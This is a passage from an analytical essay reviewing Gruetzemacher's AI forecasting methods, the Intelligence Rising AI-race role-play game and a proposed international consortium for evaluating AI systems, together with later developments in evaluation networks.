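Gruetzemacher calls steps two to four "judgmental distillation mapping". The interviews are the most attractive part. Forecasters might show an expert an extended trend line, then ask whether it is reasonable and what economic limits could stop it. Asking about those limits might have corrected the 2018 respondents' forecast about computing power. In the 2019 paper, Gruetzemacher already recognized that the trend behind that forecast was economically unsustainable.

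Judgmental distillation mapping produces a map, which makes it a form of scenario mapping, Gruetzemacher's name for techniques that can connect many possible developments in a network. Ordinary scenario planning usually ends with three or four scenarios. Scenario network mapping, an older technique, typically ends with 30 to 50 linked scenarios but no probabilities. Judgmental distillation mapping handles 6 to 30 and gives a range of dates for each.

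In *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) adapted scenario network mapping so that a group could map possible paths to AGI. They had a failed attempt to learn from. Researchers at a 2009 workshop had tried to draw a single road to AGI, but had trouble agreeing on a direction because each favored the route that suited their own system. The organizers compared the result to a mountain with many ways up, where nobody at the bottom can tell which is easiest.

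The new process keeps all the routes. It takes 15 to 20 experts about 16 hours over four sessions. In the first, they vote on the most important recent milestones in AI. They put each winner in the middle of a large sheet of paper, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and join related sheets with ribbon. In the second session, one group works forward from today's technology while another works backward from different visions of AGI. In the third, the experts connect the two halves, find gaps, and break up any item too vague to be useful. In the last, they finalize the map and add a layer of milestones that would show progress along each route.

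Gruetzemacher and Paradice tried out the idea in one development workshop with early-career AGI researchers. Participants vote repeatedly on what to keep, and at the end they remove unpopular milestones. This makes the map readable, but a weakness is that it could also remove an unlikely-looking route that only one participant understands.

In *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk request for participation*, another researcher names Gruetzemacher as one of the few to have done comprehensive scenario modeling, but uses a different technique. Participants rank separate elements of possible scenarios, and a model then combines and groups them.

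### A small worked example

An example with invented numbers shows what the simulation adds. Suppose a robot that can tidy any home requires a dexterous hand and software that can plan household chores, neither of which exists yet. Each is equally likely to arrive in 2, 5 or 8 years, independently of the other. Once both exist, engineers will need one more year to combine them.

The robot needs both parts, so only the later arrival matters. Of the nine equally likely pairs of dates, the later date is year 2 in one, year 5 in three and year 8 in five. Adding the extra year gives the robot a 1 in 9 chance of arriving in year 3, a 3 in 9 chance of year 6 and a 5 in 9 chance of year 9. The robot's median is therefore nine years, even though each part has a median of five.

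A real map has too many combinations to list by hand, so a computer runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws random dates for the nearest technologies thousands of times, works out the consequences each time, and counts the results.

The answer depends heavily on what the arrows mean. If a single breakthrough delivered the hand and the software at the same time, the robot's median would fall from nine years to six. If either part were enough on its own, and the extra year still applied, the median would be three years. Experts choose the arrows by judgment, so a simulation can produce precise-looking dates from a guess about how technologies depend on each other. This is a reason to publish the map with the dates, so that others can object to a particular arrow.

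The method is also expensive because it needs many experts and, for the best results, a team of forecasters. The forecasters must decide what to show each expert and how to merge the answers, which gives their own opinions many chances to influence the result. Gruetzemacher acknowledged these costs and suggested that organizations could pay experts for their time.

### Has anyone shown that it works?

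In the 2020 preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated the framework in practice. But in his dissertation, which Auburn put online in July of that year, Gruetzemacher described his study as the first he knew of to demonstrate such a framework in any context. According to the abstract, he demonstrated both of his new mapping techniques, and two of the techniques in the study produced forecasts.

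Even if the dissertation is the better guide, a demonstration shows only that someone can carry out the steps. Whether the resulting dates are better than those from an ordinary survey depends on later events. In the 2019 paper, Gruetzemacher sensibly proposed that forecasters include events one to three years away and compare their accuracy with that of existing methods. This test applies the agenda's top question to its lead author's own method. If the framework did no better, forecasters would have to consider whether its help with planning justified the resources it required.

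### Checking forecasts since then

Others have since worked on the validation problem. In a self-published audit, *The Validation Crisis*, Saks (2026) argues that the debate over AGI dates relies on forecasts nobody has validated. He recalculated the 95% ranges of five forecasts using a correction inspired by quantitative finance, and every range widened visibly. But he also applied the approach to a preregistered prediction of his own, which failed, so the correction needs validating too.

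Todd's scoring of 18 months of AI forecasts, published in October 2026, is more direct evidence because it compares forecasts with events. Forecasters with strong records had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September. These targets were exact enough to make the errors obvious. However, the revenue and test scores both reflect the same burst of progress, so they are closer to one test than to many. A method that did badly in this period might do well if progress slowed.

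Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), from the forecasting platform Metaculus, compares forecasters rather than checking a particular view of AI. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small that spring, and 20 points a year before that.

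Bots could help with a practical problem in the agenda. Gruetzemacher and colleagues worried that too many surveys would tire out the small pool of AI experts, and advised inexperienced researchers to practice on doctoral students. Bots can answer the same questions every week, in numbers no panel of 12 people could match. But the tie is based on only four months of questions.

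## What can role-play games and international institutions add to forecasts?

A forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability does not determine what governments should do about it. Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, argued that this question is among the hardest kinds in public policy and that the usual methods of science and engineering won't answer it.

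The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described "wicked problems" in 1973. Poverty, terrorism and tax reform are common examples. People disagree about what the problem is, no test quickly shows whether a policy has worked, and planners never reach a point where they are finished. They can't learn by trial and error either, because every attempt has consequences that count. In 2007, Kelly Levin and colleagues called climate change a "super wicked" problem because it has four further features:

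1. Time is running out.
2. No central authority controls the problem.
3. The people trying to end the problem also help to cause it.
4. People choose short-term benefits despite strong evidence of later harm, a habit known as hyperbolic discounting.

Gruetzemacher applied this list to job losses from automation, military AI and the safe development of AGI. He called these problems "entangled" because each can change the others. For example, mass unemployment might bring to power a government that abandons agreements on AI safety, and tiny spy drones might steal secrets from AGI projects. Dealing with each problem separately could therefore make the overall situation worse.

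The four features fit AI unevenly. The lack of a central authority is the clearest match, since nobody can order both the United States and China to stop building something. Even so, far fewer organizations build advanced AI than emit carbon. Military AI is a good example of people causing the problem they want to end, because a state that favors limits on autonomous weapons has a reason to finish developing its own before signing an agreement.

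The claim that time is running out was weaker in 2018. Gruetzemacher's evidence for AGI was a survey in which most experts expected it within 100 years, which is too long a period to suggest urgency. The claim is stronger now that AI has repeatedly progressed faster than experts expected. Hyperbolic discounting fits least well. It involves accepting a risk but putting off action despite strong evidence of harm, while many people who oppose slowing AI down doubt, perhaps wrongly, that the harm will come.

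To address this super wicked problem, Gruetzemacher advised organizing discussion among everyone with a stake in AI and watching for early policies that later become hard to reverse. Since people can't learn to handle the problem by trial and error, another possible approach is to let them make their mistakes in a game.

### Playing through an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise, a facilitated role-play game, about a race to build radically transformative AI. Shahar Avin of Cambridge and two Oxford researchers tried out a free-form version in 2017. Avin, Gruetzemacher and James Fox then developed it, and a larger group gave it fixed rules in 2019. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years:

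1. Every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything from a visa program to a naval blockade. The limit forces players to decide what deserves a leader's attention.
2. Every team also divides its research effort along a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which others.
3. The teams commit to their moves without seeing each other's, and they can keep some of them secret.
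4. The facilitator decides what happens, using judgment, dice and each team's budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

If a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll usually determines whether the system is safe.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. Avin ran 20 games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, including some they ran together. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had run none, led the collection of their reflections. Each facilitator reread the forms he had filled out after his games and separately listed lessons for policymakers, recurring behavior and changes in his own views. The three then met and sorted what they had listed into labeled groups.

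They found 12 clusters of recurring behavior. The table shows five, with the rules that probably encouraged each.

| Pattern | What tends to happen | Rules that encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Teams steal research secrets or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Teams can act in secret, and cyber power is one way to win |
| Several winners | More than one team builds radically transformative AI on the final turn | All teams climb the same technology tree, and a public breakthrough helps everyone |
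| National blocs | The Chinese government and company plan as one team, while US companies side with Washington | Companies and governments come in national pairs |
| Slow governments | Officials respond to harms from existing products while companies move on to the next | Companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| Fragile cooperation | Few games produce an agreement to slow down or build the technology jointly, and usually at least one party breaks it | The facilitator may privately ask each party whether it wants to defect |

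Having several winners is dangerous because each team rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everyone. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe (an invented figure), independently of the others, two systems would both be safe 64% of the time, and three would all be safe about 51% of the time.

Players rarely gave up the race. In almost every game, when a team was about to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator explicitly gave it the option to delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew the arguments for doing so. Some games went better because players paused earlier, before anyone had reached AGI.

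The facilitators' views changed too. They became much more worried that a country losing the race would start a war to stop the winner. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states, because they thought this far better than a global catastrophe. They concluded that giving companies and governments more information would not be enough unless their incentives also changed.

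The game's designers made technology advance faster than their own median estimates so that players would consider rapid change. By 2024, they found the faster pace surprisingly accurate, but the article gives no dated predictions from the technology tree that a reader could score. They also focused the game on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft and missed the importance of smaller companies, including OpenAI, which produced many of the best systems.

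### What a game can be evidence for

The table's right-hand column is the main reason for caution. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies would outpace governments that failed to act early. The fact that this happened in most games shows that the rules worked as intended and few players overcame them, but it isn't independent evidence that real governments are slow. The study also excluded games with a "policy tree", a list added in 2023 to reflect newer research on AI policy. Players in government roles might have seemed more inventive if they had used it.

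The same three people helped design the game, judged the moves and wrote the paper. They also shared lessons between games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. They filed forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied more on memory for the rest. The form included ratings of how strongly 11 themes appeared, but the article mostly describes frequency with words such as "often" and "most". Counts from even the 17 documented games would have let readers see whether "often" meant nine games or 16.

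The players were an unusual group. In 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very interested in AI risk. Most players came from Europe and North America, which makes the findings about China especially doubtful. The facilitators saw the Chinese team as at least as careful about safety as the American one, but this is evidence of how mostly Western players imagine Chinese leaders and seems a poor reason to be more comfortable with China winning.

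Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge nearly all these limitations and describe the game as primarily for teaching. That's a good defense of the game, since flight simulators are useful for training pilots even though nobody uses them to estimate how often engines fail. But it's a weaker defense of the article, which also recommends that governments start assessing whether they might need to nationalize AI companies. There may be good arguments for such preparation, but the behavior of a few dozen groups of players adds little to them.

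The experts behind Gruetzemacher's research agenda rated role-play games 4.38 out of 5 for feasibility but only 2.91 for importance, close to the bottom of the list of methods. The 2025 article cites the agenda on the feasibility of games but doesn't mention the importance score.

A game can still be evidence of what is possible. If players find a way around a proposed treaty in an afternoon, its drafters should want to know, even if the players are unrepresentative. Games could also test the effect of a rule. Facilitators could randomly assign groups to play with or without strong inspections, then have outsiders who don't know the study's purpose count the broken agreements. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that other teams build and run their own games, which would help separate the effects of this game's design from more general patterns.

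The facilitators report that the game left players more humble about strategy and more willing to take transformative AI seriously, but they base this on conversations during and just after play. In the article's preprint, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues promised an evaluation of participants by Mani and colleagues. In the published article, they still describe this evaluation, which will use surveys and interviews, as forthcoming. To show convincingly that the game teaches well, the researchers would need to question players before the game and again some months later, and compare them with similar people who hadn't played.

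### An international body to test AI systems

Players who signed agreements often couldn't reliably check whether others were keeping them, and they rarely prioritized audits of AI companies. Gruetzemacher had already worked on this problem outside the game. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organization to coordinate evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause.

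They had three main complaints about how such testing worked in 2023. There were few evaluators, and they were often close to the companies whose systems they tested. Of the six outside evaluators they listed, they thought only the RAND Corporation had a strong record of objective research. One of the proposal's 15 authors worked at Apollo Research, which was also on the list. Effort was also poorly distributed, so many groups might test for deception while nobody studied whether AI would concentrate political power. And if a law required every system to pass an evaluation but let developers choose the evaluator, the most lenient evaluators would win the most customers.

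The consortium would bring together AI developers and independent evaluators, and act as an intermediary between them and governments. Members with a conflict of interest, such as developers, might have no vote on standards. Testing could work as follows:

1. A developer applies to the consortium before training a large system.
2. The consortium classifies it as a "frontier" system, at the limit of current abilities, or a "fringe" system, similar to ones that evaluators already understand. The main criterion is the computing power used in training.
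3. The consortium assigns certified evaluators to the system at fixed prices. Frontier systems also get continual "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior.
4. Each evaluator recommends approval or rejection.
5. If evaluators find a dangerous new ability, the consortium warns other developers and coordinates a response, which might be a joint pause. It then updates its standards.

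Assigning evaluators at fixed prices is the most important part of this design, because evaluators could not win customers by being lenient. The consortium would still have to recognize good work when certifying evaluators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also admit that price fixing might need an exception to US antitrust law.

A system like this could make it less important to forecast the right date. Anthropic's safety policy, which the proposal draws on, requires the company to define warning signs for the next level of danger before it trains systems at the current level. Such a rule takes effect when a test detects a dangerous ability, whether in 2028 or 2045. Forecasts would still help evaluators decide which tests to develop first. A dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for could also go undetected.

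Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not settle how to fund the consortium. Fees from developers would make it depend on the companies it oversees, while government subsidies would expose it to threats of budget cuts. It could instead follow CERN, the European physics laboratory, where member states contribute according to national income but have one vote each. Larger contributors have sometimes tried to gain more influence there, mostly without success.

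The proposal also has to overcome companies' reluctance. Researchers at Google DeepMind had suggested that developers are best placed to test their own systems' capabilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reply that states let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect highly sensitive nuclear sites. The comparison shows that outsiders can inspect secret technology. But those states accepted inspection by treaty, and a voluntary consortium could not bind companies in the same way.

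Countries that stay out of the consortium are a harder problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare the consortium with a company that certifies organic food. If one country ignores the organic label, shoppers elsewhere can still trust it, but an unsafe AI system built in one country can harm people in all the others. They accept that a national body would be easier to set up and have more power to enforce its decisions. They also accept that the need for coordination matters more than their particular design. Starting nationally seems better, because most leading developers are in a few countries and other countries could copy a national scheme that works.

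Governments have since built a looser body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the ten members that founded it in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator.

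The network has taken up part of the consortium's work on standards. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul, held as the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's best performance, keep records and make results comparable. Comparable results would also help forecasters, who can't judge a forecast about AI progress if two laboratories measure it differently.

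But this is advice to evaluators, and AISI's account includes no system for certifying them or assigning them to developers. It therefore leaves the danger of developers shopping for a lenient evaluator much the same as in 2023. The supply of evaluators is also still limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the specialized outside organizations as far less mature than ordinary security auditors, and locates all of them in the United States and the United Kingdom. China is not a member of the network, so even binding rules among its members would cover only one side of the race in Intelligence Rising.
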